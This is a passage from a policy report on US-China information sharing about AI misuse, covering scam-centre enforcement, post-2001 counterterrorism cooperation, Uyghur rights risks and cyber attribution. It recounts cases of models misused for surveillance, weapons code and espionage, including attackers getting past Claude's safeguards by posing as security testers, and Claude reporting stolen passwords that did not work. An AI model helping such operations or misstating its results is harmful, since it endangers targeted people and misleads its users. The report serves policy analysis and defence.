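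The commission's best evidence comes from Chinese law and police practice. In 2021 China's highest court issued guidance on fraud committed from abroad against residents of China, and its wording appeared to leave out foreign victims. In December 2025 the Ministry of Public Security published a list of 100 wanted criminals, all sought for scams "targeting Chinese citizens". Meanwhile, some scammers sent home by Southeast Asian countries were setting up small operations in Chinese flats and offices and targeting only foreigners.

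The court closed the legal gap in July 2024 by making clear that online fraud against people outside China is also a crime. The commission accepts this but finds that prosecutions remain rare, with at least 40 known cases in recent years. It explains that foreign victims almost never report to the Chinese police, so prosecutors have little evidence.

Information sharing could help solve the lack of evidence. If the FBI sent Chinese police the complaints of 50 American victims and the wallet addresses they had paid, a prosecutor in China would have evidence to take to court. If nothing happened after several such reports, the charge of deliberate neglect would be much stronger. At present it is hard to tell whether Chinese authorities are unwilling to act or lack evidence.

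The commission also argues that China uses the scam problem to place its police in other countries and increase its influence there. It cites Chinese offers of joint operations and police cooperation to several African governments. China can seek influence and also want to stop fraud. A Chinese officer sent to Nigeria, for example, may catch fraudsters and also make the Nigerian police more dependent on China.

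China describes its campaign differently. It says it has worked with more than 30 countries, broken up four major criminal gangs in Myanmar's Kokang region, and brought back more than 20,000 fraud suspects in 2026 alone. In September it launched an international alliance against online fraud with 46 founding members. Xinhua's *Chinese police dismantle transnational fraud ring with 257 suspects detained* (2026) gives these figures but is mainly about a gang accused of robbing elderly people through fake investment projects. Police in Jilin province traced more than 6 billion yuan (about $888 million) in suspected funds. They arrested 101 people in China, and police in Laos, Singapore and Cambodia helped catch the other 156.

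It would be hard to call this a show. According to the commission, more than 8,000 suspects were returned from Southeast Asia in 2025, so the pace seems to have risen sharply. But the commission's charge is about whose money the gangs were stealing, so the number of arrests doesn't refute it. China could arrest 20,000 people a year and still leave alone the gangs that target Americans.

The Dubai operation, which came after the commission's report, counts a little against the charge because, according to the American account, the centres targeted Americans. It is hard to say how much it counts, since the ministry's role is undefined. American police also have their own priorities. The Justice Department set up its Scam Center Strike Force, a joint team of prosecutors and investigators, to protect Americans, and it is not expected to spend its time on victims in China. Any exchange has to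 work even though each country's police put their own citizens first.

### Why fraud works better than hacking

Many real fraud gangs, like the invented one, have victims in both the United States and China and work from a third country. Both features make it easier for the two governments to cooperate. Hacking cases often have neither, and the victim may be a company or ministry that wants to hide its weaknesses.

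Fraud also leaves payments that police can trace. Most cryptocurrencies keep a permanent public record of transfers, so the FBI can send Chinese police a wallet address without revealing a secret method, and the Chinese police can check the payments themselves. American authorities have shown that such tracing can work on a large scale. The Strike Force and its partners had frozen about $700 million in suspected scam proceeds by April 2026 and more than $1 billion by late October, according to a Justice Department statement in Alaska Native News' *Scam Center Strike Force Expands Reach to Target Global Crime Syndicates* (2026).

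Warning victims can be valuable even when nobody is arrested. Since 2024 the FBI and the Secret Service have been looking for victims of ongoing cryptocurrency scams and warning them. By March 2026 they had reached 8,935 victims, 77% of whom had not known they were being scammed. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* estimates that the warnings saved about $563 million, or roughly $63,000 per victim. The estimate depends on guesses about what people would otherwise have paid. Even if it is several times too high, it strengthens the case for starting with warnings about individual victims.

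These advantages are not permanent. If gangs each target a single nationality, as the commission says many already do, the same gang no longer harms both countries. If scammers return to China, no third country can arrest them. Traceable money can also cause disputes, as the Prince Group's bitcoin did.

The rule for deciding whether to send a report gives a rough idea of how much selective enforcement matters. Suppose the gang robs only Americans and the chance that Chinese police act falls from the 50% assumed earlier to 20%. With the other numbers unchanged, the benefits of sharing are 4 and the costs 2, so the United States should still share. If it also expects nothing in return, the benefits fall to 2, the same as the costs, and it has no reason to prefer sharing. On these invented numbers, selective enforcement weakens the case for cooperating on fraud but does not eliminate it.

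### Did any of these cases involve AI?

None of these operations is known to have involved evidence of AI use. No public account of the Dubai operation from the American authorities, Dubai Police or the Chinese ministry mentions AI, and neither does INTERPOL's account of First Light. In Madagascar, the alleged leader gave his workers scripts and pictures to send to victims, but nothing in the published details indicates that an AI model produced them.

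Some of the gangs very probably used AI. The commission cites former workers in Myanmar's scam compounds who described ChatGPT as the most common AI tool there. One man from Kenya had used it to pass as a Texas cattle rancher, relying on it for local expressions and answers to detailed questions. An advertiser in Cambodia claimed to have installed face-swapping software in more than 1,000 compounds.

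Police may have left AI out because they did not need evidence of it. To convict someone of fraud, a prosecutor has to prove the lie and the intent to take the money, and it makes little difference whether a person or a model wrote the message. Investigators with thousands of phones to search will look first for victims, payments and the names of bosses.

Police may therefore already hold the evidence. A phone from a scam centre could show which AI service a worker used and under what account name. The FBI could give that name to the company, which could look for other accounts that the same gang controlled. In the Poipet case, OpenAI instead gave information to the authorities. Chinese police hold phones and suspects from many more scam centres than the FBI does, and some of the accounts on those phones are probably with American companies.

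## What does cooperation against terrorism show?

The United States and China have never agreed on who is a terrorist, though they agree that selling fentanyl and robbing pensioners are crimes, even when they argue about who should stop them. Chan lists counterterrorism among the fields in which the two countries have shared information, and they did so with some enthusiasm after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But they soon disagreed about a small group of Uyghur militants, and were still arguing about the group almost 20 years later.

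### The exchange after 2001

China had its own reasons to help. It blamed Uyghur separatists for 1990s bombings in Xinjiang, in the country's far north-west, and some Uyghurs had reportedly trained in Afghanistan. President Jiang Zemin promised cooperation the day after the September 11 attacks, and Chinese counterterrorism experts were in Washington two weeks later.

*U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation* (Kan 2010), a report for the US Congress, describes how the United States and China agreed in December 2001 to hold consultations twice a year and to set up a working group on terrorist finance. Officials held the first meeting on terrorist finance in May 2002. China also agreed in December to consider a long-standing American request for an FBI office at the embassy in Beijing. It approved the office in February 2002, and the FBI's officer arrived in September.

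Less is known about what information they exchanged. In December 2002 James Kelly, the senior State Department official for East Asia, said that the United States was sharing counterterrorism information with China "to an unprecedented extent" while making its own judgments. Neither government is known to have published a count of the exchanges or an example of a plot that the exchanges stopped. In June 2007 Thomas Fuentes, an FBI assistant director, asked for more information in Beijing and said the bureau was still assessing whether China's claims about the terrorist threat were valid.

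Cooperation on shipping left a clearer record. Under the Container Security Initiative, American customs officers work in foreign ports and pick out suspicious containers before they sail for the United States. China joined in July 2003, and the American team started work in Shanghai in April 2005. Hong Kong, which has its own customs service, had started in 2002 and had a better reputation for cooperation. In November 2005 China also agreed to let the United States install radiation detectors at its ports. Neither project required the two governments to agree on who was a suspect, since a detector reacts to uranium no matter who packed the container.

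China was similarly selective about help with the 2008 Olympics in Beijing. It turned down help from the Pentagon, which had assisted with security at the Athens games. According to press reports, it accepted a US Energy Department team that specialised in finding radiological bombs, and the US government approved exports of equipment for detecting explosives and radiation. American officials struggled to get China's security plans. Representative Sander Levin worried that Chinese police would keep any surveillance equipment after the games and use it on activists and minorities.

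Kan judges that counterterrorism cooperation between the United States and China was limited, though the common cause helped steady their relations. The two countries shared equipment and specialists more easily than plans or intelligence.

### The East Turkestan Islamic Movement

Many Uyghurs call Xinjiang "East Turkestan". In December 2001 Francis Taylor, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, said in Beijing that some people from western China had fought alongside Al Qaeda, but that the United States did not regard "East Turkestan" forces as terrorists. Eight months later the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, announced in Beijing that Washington had designated one such group, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), as terrorist and would freeze its assets. The United States and China, with Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan, then asked the United Nations to list it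 too.

In between, China had published a report that blamed ETIM and other groups for the attacks of the 1990s and linked them to Osama bin Laden. American officials said they had their own evidence of links to Al Qaeda, and the US embassy in Beijing suggested that ETIM had planned to attack the US embassy in Kyrgyzstan. The public evidence for that plot was thin. The Kyrgyz foreign ministry mentioned a Uyghur caught with a map of embassies. Kelly insisted that the US had designated ETIM "not as a concession to the PRC", but Armitage had announced the designation while thanking China for its support at the UN Security Council, so it was easy to suspect a trade.

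Kan found no mention of ETIM before 2000, and no group of that name had claimed the attacks of the 1990s. China's report described bombings in early 1998, but no news outlet had covered them, and Xinjiang's own leaders had reported no major violence that year.

Most likely, a small armed group existed and China exaggerated its role. Hasan Mahsum, whom China named as ETIM's leader, ran a Uyghur camp in Afghanistan until the American invasion. He denied organisational links with Al Qaeda, but his deputy later said that the group had sent trained fighters into China and had met bin Laden in 1999. In 2009 the US Treasury sanctioned Mahsum's successor, Abdul Haq, saying that he had been a member of Al Qaeda's leadership council as of 2005.

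China also used the word "terrorist" for people whom American politicians welcomed. Its first list of wanted terrorists, in December 2003, named four organisations, including the World Uyghur Youth Congress. The Youth Congress soon merged into the World Uyghur Congress, which held its 2009 assembly in the US Capitol visitor centre. Six members of Congress spoke there. The first person on the list was Mahsum, whom Pakistani troops had killed two months earlier. The United States refused to designate any of the other groups.

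### The files at Guantanamo

In 2002 the United States was holding 22 Uyghurs, captured in Afghanistan and Pakistan, at its military prison in Guantanamo Bay. That September, a few weeks after the designation, it let Chinese officials question all of them over seven to ten days. *Chinese Interrogation vs. Congressional Oversight* (2009), the record of a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing, includes the detainees' complaints. They said the Chinese officials had threatened them and that American staff had given the officials files with the detainees' real names and those of their families in China. According to one congressman, Americans had promised the prisoners that this information would stay confidential.

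The Justice Department's inspector general described a detainee who said that somebody woke him every 15 minutes the night before his interrogation (ABC News, *U.S. Soldiers Did 'Dirty Work' for Chinese Interrogators*). The FBI agent who took his account understood that either the Chinese or Americans acting at their request had done this.

Alan Liotta, a Pentagon official, told the hearing that the department had always required foreign visitors to agree to follow its rules. Such rules can control what happens in an interview room but not what a government later does with a list of relatives.

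The United States then refused to send the men to China because it feared that the authorities there would torture or execute them. Beijing still demanded their return. American diplomats asked more than 100 countries to take the men, and by early 2010 they had settled 17 in Albania, Bermuda, Palau and Switzerland. If the detainees' account is right, Washington had already given Beijing their names, and the combination of sharing the names and refusing the return satisfied neither the Chinese government nor its critics.

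The case also shows what can go wrong when a government relies on an accusation without seeing the evidence. In June 2008 an American appeals court threw out the finding that one of the men, Huzaifa Parhat, was an enemy combatant. The finding depended on classified documents that gave no sources for their main claims about the Uyghur group. Parhat argued that several of those claims came from the Chinese government. If so, the United States had held him partly on the word of the state he had fled. A misuse report could do the same harm if it called a user a terrorist without including the messages that led to the accusation.

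### Removal from a US list

In October 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, signed an order removing ETIM from an American terrorist list. According to DW's *US removes China-condemned group from terror list* (2020), he did so because there was "no credible evidence" that the group still existed. Headlines overstated the change, because Pompeo removed the group from only one of several lists.

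| List | Main effect | ETIM's position at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 13224 | Freezes assets | Listed since 2002 |
| UN Security Council sanctions | Require all members to freeze assets | Listed since 2002 |
| US Terrorist Exclusion List | Keeps members out of the country | Listed in 2004, removed in 2020 |
| US Foreign Terrorist Organizations | Makes material support a crime | Never listed |

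The U.S. State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020* explains that Washington kept the first listing only to meet its UN obligations. It also treats the Turkistan Islamic Party, a violent group active in Syria and Afghanistan, as a separate organisation that Beijing wrongly calls ETIM. Ten years earlier, Kan thought the two names probably referred to the same group.

China's foreign ministry reacted angrily, with its spokesman Wang Wenbin telling a briefing that "terrorism is terrorism" (Mo 2020, China Daily). The South China Morning Post quoted him accusing the United States of "double standards" and of holding back international cooperation on counterterrorism.

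The charge has some force. The United States listed the group when it wanted Chinese support and partly reversed itself when relations were very bad, even though a possible successor to the group was still fighting. But Beijing's standard also seems to depend on who the attacker is. In July 2008, bombs on two buses in Kunming killed two people, and the police ministry called the attack sabotage. Earlier that year, police in Xinjiang had called a group of Uyghurs terrorists after a raid that found axes, knives and books.

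Cooperation also declined for other reasons, including American complaints since 2007 about Chinese weapons reaching fighters in Afghanistan. But the dispute made each side doubt the information it most needed from the other. The FBI could not tell whether Chinese warnings were genuine, and China saw that it would not get the suspects it wanted even when their group was on the UN's list. The State Department's 2020 survey of China's counterterrorism partnerships covers drills and working groups with Russia and others but mentions no exchange with the United States.

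### Reports that could expose dissidents

Suppose a Uyghur living in Turkey asks an American chatbot to help with a leaflet that calls for an independent East Turkestan without advocating violence. The company's classifier flags the conversation as extremism, and a busy FBI officer forwards it to Beijing with a batch of similar cases. The Chinese authorities regard separatism as a crime, so police in Xinjiang could visit his parents within a day.

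The main human-rights objection to sharing reports about terrorism concerns China's counterterrorism policies. The State Department accuses China of using counterterrorism as a pretext for genocide in Xinjiang, where it says the authorities have detained more than one million people since 2017. It also complains that China defines terrorism broadly and "cyber terrorism" unclearly, which matters for anything involving AI. China says that its camps were vocational training centres and that its policies have prevented any terrorist attack in the country since 2016.

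Two cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report illustrate the danger. In one, an operation aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to track and recruit Uyghur fighters in Syria who had joined the new Syrian army and whose units Beijing calls terrorist. The operator looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang whom the authorities could use as leverage. It also planned a campaign to discredit Uyghur journalists abroad. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. In the other case, a local state security bureau produced daily reports that treated Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism, and it asked for details of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey.

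Sharing information about a real attacker can also cause problems. In August 2008 two men killed 16 border guards in the Xinjiang city of Kashgar, and the US National Counterterrorism Center counted it as a terrorist attack. The following April, Chinese authorities announced the men's death sentences to about 4,000 people in a stadium, then executed the two men. If US officials had passed on an American company's records that helped to convict them, those officials would have contributed to a kind of justice that their own government condemns.

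Receiving reports from China is also dangerous. China might accuse a Uyghur in Virginia of using a Chinese model to plan terrorism. The FBI would have to investigate because the accusation might be true, and any question it sent to Beijing could reveal where the person lived.

The simplest safeguard is to share methods and leave out names. Officers handling a report would also have to remove details that identify someone indirectly, such as a home village or the route of a protest march. A second safeguard is to describe what the user did without labelling him. Another government can check the claim that a user asked how to bomb a railway station, but it can read almost anything into the word "extremist".

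The two governments could also agree to name only members of groups on the UN's list, which both accept. But ETIM is on that list, so the rule would fail in the case that has caused most of the trouble. It would be better to send a name only when there is evidence of a specific plan to kill people, and only after officials outside the police have reviewed it. These limits would make some reports less useful, and China would probably see them as another double standard.

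### Nuclear security

The two countries did better at preventing nuclear terrorism together. In 2010 they agreed to build a training centre near Beijing for people who guard nuclear material. American national laboratories and a Pentagon agency contributed equipment and expertise, according to Sandia LabNews, the newspaper of one of those laboratories. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary Moniz and Chinese Atomic Energy Authority Open New Nuclear* (2016) mentions more than 50 training sessions and technical exchanges before the centre opened in March 2016. Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016) reports that both countries paid for the centre, which can train about 2,000 people a year from China and the rest of the region.

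Guards protecting uranium need to know how a thief might get in much more than which group the thief belongs to, so the two sides could share training and technology while disagreeing about ETIM. In July 2018, when China was already detaining large numbers of Uyghurs, they held a joint workshop at the centre on how to stop nuclear smuggling. The U.S. State Department's *United States and China Host Regional Counter Nuclear Smuggling Workshop* (2018) lists participants from Mongolia and five Central Asian countries, several of which border Xinjiang. The two governments also helped remove highly enriched uranium from Nigeria that year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *In the News* (2019).

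The cooperation left out the military sector, which the Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* describes as arguably the most important. It also ended at the official level, which NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, blames on strategic competition between the two countries. Experts still meet unofficially, and gathered at the centre in July 2026. Thorpe (2026) reports that their agenda included the role of AI in nuclear security and that official channels were down.

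Leaving out names avoided the quarrel over who is a terrorist, but it did not protect the work from the wider rivalry. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be joint training in how to test whether a model helps people make weapons, which would mostly serve to deny terrorists access.

### How terrorists have used AI

The best-documented attacks involving AI so far were carried out by Americans in the United States. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a rented Tesla truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT about explosives. Four months later a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, an attack the FBI called terrorism. According to court papers, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. It is unclear how much the models added to what the men could have found elsewhere. Chinese police would probably have had nothing to contribute in either case.

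Anthropic's September report describes a more ambitious group in northern Yemen, which used Claude to write software for guided rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired one rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic did not say who the group worked for. The Houthis, an armed movement, control most of northern Yemen. The United States lists them as a terrorist organisation but China does not, so if the group belongs to the Houthis, the two governments might not even agree that this is a case of terrorism.

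Evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. Anthropic described five cases of research on viruses and toxins that could lead to medicines or to weapons. The people involved were all working scientists, most with links to state institutions or programmes, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. It separately checked 30 days of activity from what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

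None of these cases shows a terrorist group trying to make a biological weapon with AI, and no such attempt is publicly known. They do show that a report might be about scientists. If those scientists work for the recipient's own government, the report may sound like an accusation that it runs a weapons programme. Anthropic also points out that users who openly state a harmful aim are often not very sophisticated. Company staff can recognise these users most easily, but more capable users are more dangerous and may look like any other researcher.

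China has at least put terrorism on the agenda. In July 2026 it hosted the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where, Xiao reports, the chair's statement called for stronger cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks. That call is more explicit than anything about AI in the September summit texts.

But a chair's statement mainly reflects the host's views and creates no duty to share information. American officials would also find the term "extremist groups" hard to accept without a definition, since Chinese officials group extremism with terrorism and separatism as the "three evil forces". Xiao mentions terrorists and criminal groups but not extremists in her own proposals, and that wording may be a better starting point.

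### Catastrophic cases compared with fraud

Both governments have reason to share a warning about a planned attack that could kill thousands of people. Neither would want a pandemic, and no official would want to explain afterwards why he had withheld a warning. But officials rarely have more than a suspicion before an attack, which can make even these warnings hard to share.

The rule for deciding whether to send a report can show how much this matters, again with invented numbers. In the fraud case, the benefits of sharing were 7 and the drawbacks 2. Suppose that stopping a catastrophic attack is worth 1,000, a hundred times as much as stopping the fraud, and that the recipient again has a 50% chance of acting. Such cases are so rare that the sender expects nothing in return. The drawback of exposure rises from 1 to 5 because the report may reveal dangerous knowledge as well as detection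 methods. If the other numbers stay the same, the drawbacks total 6.

If there is a 1% chance that the plot is real, the expected benefit of sharing is 5, and the sender should stay silent. At 2% the benefit is 10, and the sender should share. At 50% it is 250, and almost no quarrel between the two governments would justify silence.

However, a government that reported every suspicion with a 2% chance of being right would be wrong 49 times out of 50. The rule includes only the sender's losses, not what might happen to the 49 innocent people, who could be students, scientists or Uyghurs with angry opinions. A wrong report about fraud can also hurt someone, but the police can usually check it against bank records. With a suspected biological plot, the only evidence to check may be what the person typed.

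A confirmed plot is therefore easier to share than fraud, but an early suspicion of a plot is harder to share than either. Since companies will mostly see suspicions, fraud is the better subject for routine reports. For a possible catastrophe, the sender could first send a warning without the suspect's name and add the name only if the evidence strengthens. The officials would also need to know each other already, and they are unlikely to get much practice from plots that occur once in several years.

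## Would each government blame the other's nationals or proxies?

The invented fraud gang works for no government, but the police investigating it would not know that at first. They would have to work out who ran the scheme, and for whom, from complaints, messages and bank transfers. Investigators call this attribution. A report to the other government would be a request for help if the police traced the scheme to an independent criminal, but an accusation if they traced it to that government's proxy.

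The United States and China have accused each other of hacking for years, so sceptics can reasonably expect them to use misuse reports to make more accusations. This is a serious objection to sharing reports about hacking, but a weaker one for fraud, because the desire for money is usually enough to explain the crime without state involvement.

### How investigators identify a culprit

Investigators usually start with technical traces, because the victim already has them. Attackers reuse servers, programs and passwords, so a match between two break-ins suggests the same people did both. Attackers also make mistakes. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker known as "frkoo" who left the address of a working server exposed. But a server can be rented or stolen, so finding it may not identify the person who used it.

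Language and working hours point to a region rather than a specific country. Someone who writes notes in Mandarin, stops work at noon Beijing time and is inactive over Chinese New Year could well be working in China or in Singapore, which has the same time zone and holiday.

A group's targets suggest its motive. A gang that steals card numbers from anyone it can reach wants money, while a group that reads the email of Ukrainian drone makers probably works for a government or hopes to sell to one. Investigators can use payments to confirm the motive if they can find out who rented the servers and where any proceeds went.

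The hardest step in attribution is linking a person to a state. Investigators may know someone's name and employer and still not know who gave the order. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that supported different political sides depending on who was paying. Some articles seemed to serve someone with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic could not identify the customers and found no evidence that a government was directing the work.

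Establishing whether hackers work for a government often takes inside information. In February 2024 somebody published hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, including employee chats and contracts with the police. A year later American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. The prosecutors alleged that i-Soon billed Chinese security agencies between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. The Ministry of Public Security is also the most likely recipient of American reports of AI misuse.

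### How AI weakens the evidence

A large, well-organised campaign used to suggest that a government was behind it, because few others could pay for enough experts. Anthropic now finds that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, and three of its cases show why.

| | Suspected Russian state group | ShinyHunters affiliates | Hunan group |
|---|---|---|---|
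| Scale | More than 20 organisations targeted | Data taken from about 200 customers of one software company | About 50 organisations targeted |
| What AI did | Rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it | Did nearly all the work in one large breach | Searched security products for unknown flaws, day and night |
| Main targets | Ukrainian and European governments, drone makers | Anyone with valuable customer data | Foreign governments and Chinese companies |
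| Evidence of profit | None described | Extortion and stolen cards | None described |

Anthropic links the Russian case to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. It bases this link on the operators' methods and targets and on earlier public reporting, and one of the operators spoke Russian. ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. Its suspected affiliates worked as fast as the state group, and one of them used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

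The Hunan group is the hardest to classify. Anthropic identifies two Chinese undergraduates among its several operators, who probably lived in Changsha, though CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credits the operation to just those two. One operator had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. In one month, one of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible "zero-days", which are flaws still unknown to the product's maker.

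Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but names no sponsor. Thirteen AI agents ran on a schedule, collecting public material that a Chinese intelligence service might want, including American military documents. Yet when the operators broke into networks by hand, all their victims were Chinese. The group took students' personal data from an education company. The operators could have been contractors, thieves, or students trying to impress an employer. Chinese police would have good reason to want information about the case, unless the group's customer turned out to be another part of the Chinese state.

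AI also weakens the other clues. If agents keep rebuilding a program, its file signature soon stops linking one attack to the next. Free attack frameworks such as PentAGI give unrelated groups the same tools. Agents can work through the night and on holidays, and a model can write fluent Mandarin for somebody who doesn't speak it.

Hackers also steal the keys that companies use to pay for AI models. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties entirely on stolen keys. In the AI company's records, the attack at first seems to come from the key's legitimate owner.

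If AI makes more criminal hacking campaigns look sophisticated, sophistication becomes weaker evidence that a state is responsible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that states run 20 of every 100 campaigns and criminals run the rest, and that 90% of state campaigns look sophisticated but only 5% of criminal ones do. Then 18 state campaigns and 4 criminal ones look sophisticated, so the chance that a state is behind a sophisticated-looking campaign is about 82%. If AI raises the criminals' figure from 5% to 60%, 48 criminal campaigns look sophisticated, and that chance falls to 27%.

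In the earlier examples, sharing was worthwhile if the chance that a proxy was responsible was below one half. Officials who still treat skill as a sign of state involvement would overestimate that chance and hold back reports worth sending.

AI also creates new evidence, because a company that runs a model can see an operation while the people behind it are still planning it. Anthropic probably would not have learned about the student's job applications from a victim's server. Companies do not get this early evidence from open models.

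### From state employees to independent criminals

There are several degrees of government involvement between a government's own staff and an ordinary criminal, and they affect what the recipient of a report is willing to do.

| Position | Documented or alleged case | Likely response to a report |
|---|---|---|
| State employee | Fake consulting firms that the FBI attributes to Chinese intelligence | Denial |
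| Contractor | i-Soon and QTFY | Denial, perhaps a quiet change of supplier |
| Tolerated criminal | The Prince Group, which allegedly bribed Chinese security officials | Depends on who is protecting the gang |
| Unprotected criminal | ShinyHunters affiliates | Investigation, if police have the time |
| Foreign user behind another country's network | The Chinese dating-app studio, which used an American address | A check of the network's records |

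In the first case, U.S. federal authorities shut down 13 websites in June 2026. According to The Washington Times (2026), the FBI said Chinese intelligence services had used AI-generated content to recruit current and former Americans with security clearances.

QTFY is a more recent contractor case than i-Soon. According to Security Affairs' *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure*, the US Justice Department says the group worked for a private company in Nanjing and sold hacking services to clients including the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence agency) and the army. Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network* reports that QTFY hid by taking over household devices such as cameras and routers around the world and sending its traffic through them. The group sometimes used devices close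 to the target, so an attack from Nanjing could seem to come from nearby.

A person's standing with a government can change. Even if Chinese officials did protect the Prince Group, China is now prosecuting its chairman, Chen Zhi. Governments also pose as private groups. A US Justice Department notice, MCAC's *Justice Department Disrupts Iranian Cyber Enabled Psychological Operations*, alleges that Iran's intelligence ministry claimed credit for hacks through websites with names such as Handala-Hack, which a reader would have taken for the work of activists.

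The United States may soon have to answer for more hacking by its own contractors. Uren (2026) reports in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that the Trump administration decided in August to recruit private hackers to act against cybercriminals. If one of them breaks into a server in Shenzhen while chasing a ransomware gang, Chinese investigators will correctly see an American contractor attacking China on its government's behalf.

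### American accusations

The best-known American accusation involving AI is the one Anthropic made in November 2025 about automated espionage. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers broke into only a handful of their targets. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding flaws and sorting stolen data, while people approved the main steps. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

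SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes that the company linked the campaign to the Chinese state with "high confidence", but the public account does not explain how. It describes a well-resourced, professionally coordinated group with valuable targets, and suggests that the operators handed access to other teams. The tools were mostly free, publicly available software. Ten months later, Anthropic found that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working, so scale and coordination would now be poor evidence of state backing. Anthropic may well have had better unpublished evidence, but a Chinese official could not check its conclusion from the public account.

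The link to a government is clearer in the case of the ChatGPT user whom OpenAI associated with Chinese law enforcement, because OpenAI could read the user's own status reports, which are better evidence of an employer than hacking skill is. Still, the user could have invented the reports or worked for a private supplier.

American officials gave more detail about QTFY. They named the company, seized web domains its tools depended on, and published a sworn statement by an FBI agent. But their first press release mistakenly listed the Senate, NASA, the Federal Reserve and other bodies all as victims, when the sworn statement showed that the hackers had targeted all of them and entered only some. The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026) reports that the Justice Department corrected the release two days later. The correction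 does not undermine the main allegation, but a similar error in a private report would give the recipient an easy reason to dismiss the rest.

The accusations of copying target companies. In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of secretly distilling Claude, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It also said that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers to those customers as the work of its own model, Kimi. The published findings on Moonshot mainly concern Claude's Opus models and do not confirm the White House's more specific charge that Moonshot built Kimi K3 with knowledge from Fable 5.

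These findings matter for misuse reports because a relay can make one user look like another. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had forwarded requests from someone working with data from a Russian defence agency. Most of the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's relay seemed to be in Singapore and Japan. An investigator who looked only at the account holders could have blamed the wrong company and country.

Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, which is a reason for others to examine its evidence. It might also have to supply the records for an American report about a fraud gang. Xiao notes that Bessent has suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies over copying, and that China's commerce ministry called such proposals a double standard. Chinese officials may therefore suspect that a report from Anthropic serves a commercial dispute, even if the report is only about stolen pensions.

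### Chinese accusations

China's most serious recent accusation concerns the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time. On 19 October 2025, the Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of attacking the center since 2022. The ministry warned that a disruption could affect communications, finance, power, transport and space launches (Cui, 2025, *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*).

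The ministry said the NSA stole information from employees' phones through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service, then used 42 types of attack tool against the centre's networks in 2023 and 2024. It said it had evidence but included none in its announcement (Fortune, 2025). The allegation is plausible because the NSA's job includes foreign espionage, but outsiders have even less evidence to check than in the QTFY case.

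Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian returned to the subject in August 2026, when reporters asked him about QTFY. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) quotes him as saying that the American statement lacked evidence and that Washington had never responded about the time centre. In the same article, an unnamed expert said that attacks by NightEagle, a group that has allegedly stolen secrets from Chinese AI, chip and defence organisations, came from the United States. The article does not explain how anyone established this.

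The American and Chinese governments have interpreted the same evidence about the hacking group Volt Typhoon differently. The United States and its allies say the group works for the Chinese state and has hidden in American infrastructure so it could cause damage in a crisis. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center replied in *Volt Typhoon* (2024) that the hackers were more likely to be ordinary criminals. It said American agencies had exaggerated the threat to get larger budgets, and that security companies wanted government contracts.

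The Chinese centre took 29 malicious files from the Western reports and found 13 of them in VirusTotal, a public database that Google owns. The database connected those files to five internet addresses. All five also appeared in a report by the security company ThreatMon about a ransomware gang called Dark Power, so the centre concluded that Volt Typhoon was probably a criminal group as well.

This is weak evidence. The five addresses seem to belong to large providers such as Microsoft and Akamai, which ordinary Windows computers contact routinely. In The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*, ThreatMon said its research did not support the connection and that it had removed the addresses from its report because they might be wrong. Trellix, another company whose work the Chinese centre had cited, also rejected the conclusion.

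The centre's one good point is that Microsoft and the allied governments published the hackers' methods and file signatures in May 2023 without explaining how they had linked the group to the Chinese state. Better evidence may have come later, in private. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese officials at a secret meeting in December 2024 connected the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but most of the Americans present took them as an admission and a warning.

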